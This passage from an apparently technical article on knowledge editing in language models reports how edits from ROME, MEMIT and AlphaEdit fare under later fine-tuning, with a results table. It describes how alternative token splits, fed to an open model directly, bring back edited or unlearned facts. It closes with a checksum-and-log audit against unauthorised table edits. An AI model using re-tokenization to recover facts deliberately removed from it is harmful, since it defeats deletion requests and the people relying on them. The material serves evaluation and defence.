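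The old answer rarely came back. In one example, ROME changed the model's answer for the developer of Windows Mobile 6.5 from Microsoft to Apple, which then had a probability of 0.992. After two passes through the web text, the most likely answers were Intel, Nokia and Google. A test that checks only for "Microsoft" would have missed this failure.

*Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?* (Cheng, Youssef and colleagues, 2025) is a larger study of 254 combinations of model, editor, number of edits and fine-tuning method. The table shows efficacy on ZsRE with 1,000 edits, before and after fine-tuning on common-sense questions.

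| Model and editor | Before | After LoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 99.1% | 84.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 77.9% | 43.5% | 81.2% |
| GPT-2 XL, AlphaEdit | 93.1% | 54.5% | 24.7% |
| Llama 2 7B, AlphaEdit | 93.2% | 50.5% | 24.4% |

The paper's text describes Llama 2's fall to 50.5% as the largest, but full fine-tuning caused larger falls. The results vary too much between models and methods for a general survival rate to be useful. AlphaEdit protects existing knowledge best in some tests, but its edits were easier to erase than MEMIT's. The team suggests that AlphaEdit stores edits in directions that ordinary text hardly uses, so fine-tuning can overwrite them without raising the fine-tuning loss.

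The two studies got different results from freezing layers during later training. Wen and Zhang kept more edits by freezing the early layers, including the edited one. When they trained only the layers after the 40th of GPT-2 XL's 48, edited facts survived as well as unedited ones. Cheng, Youssef and colleagues found that training only the unedited layers erased more edits than training every layer, possibly because an edit depends on a particular input vector, which can change when earlier layers are trained.

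Neither study includes an editor that changes table rows. Freezing the updated rows during fine-tuning would preserve their values exactly, but the training would still change how the body uses them.

### The same text in different tokens

A tokenizer normally splits a given text in one standard way, but the vocabulary usually allows many others. For example, "Brandt" could be split into "Brand" and "t" or into "Br" and "andt". Anyone who runs an open model can choose a different split by feeding it token numbers directly. The model can often still interpret the text correctly, but it looks up different embedding rows. Edits keyed to tokens are especially vulnerable to this, because an update for "Brand" and "t" doesn't apply to "Br" and "andt".

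Edits to the body have a related problem, because splitting the same text into different tokens also changes the vectors that reach the edited layer. *The Tokens Remember* (Baser, Nawal and colleagues, September 2026) reports that edited or unlearned facts often return this way. On average, 38.6% of the alternative splits tested produced the old answer.

The tests covered Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 13B, Tulu 3 8B and Tulu 3.1 8B. The six methods were MEMIT, AlphaEdit, RECT, PRUNE, CoME and an unlearning method called LTU. None of them edits lookup tables. The average rate for each combination of model, method and dataset ranged from about 20% to 59%.

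These rates need a baseline, because an unusual split can make even an unedited model fail. In one test with MEMIT, 70.1% of the alternative splits gave the old answer before the edit and 43.8% did after it, so the edit reduced the rate by less than half.

For table edits, the update wouldn't apply, which would make the old answer more likely. But the model would also miss the original rows for the name, so it might not recall the fact at all. This would be straightforward to test on EngramEdit.

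Baser and colleagues also included such splits in later edits. As a result, fewer old answers returned, but more of the neighbouring facts changed.

How much this matters depends on the purpose of the edit. In a hosted service, the provider controls the tokenizer, so for a routine correction it may be enough to test capitals, hyphens and common misspellings. For a deletion request in a model with public weights, a tester should reject any edit that lets the old answer return.

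### Keeping a record of changed rows

A small table that anyone can rewrite also makes unwanted changes easy. Cai and colleagues recommend verifying each update, letting only authorised people make edits, and auditing the effects.

Tables make part of this audit easy, because the program can compare each row with a trusted copy:

1. Before any edits, save a copy of the table where the people and programs that make edits can't write to it.
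2. Calculate a checksum, a short number that changes if the data changes, for each block of rows.
3. Before each release, recalculate the checksums and compare the rows one by one in any block that differs.
4. Check every changed row against a log that records its old and new values, the reason, the person who approved it and the test results.
5. Restore any row that differs without an entry in the log.

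If an edit stores updates outside the main table, as EngramEdit does, the tester should also compare that store, including the run of tokens attached to each vector. The tester also needs a trusted copy of the tokenizer, because a changed tokenizer can map the same text to different rows without altering the table.

The comparison finds every changed number but doesn't show what a change does. In a hashed table, many runs share a row, so the row number alone doesn't identify the affected texts. The log should also list the runs that the engineer meant to change, so that the next tester has a starting point for the spillover test.
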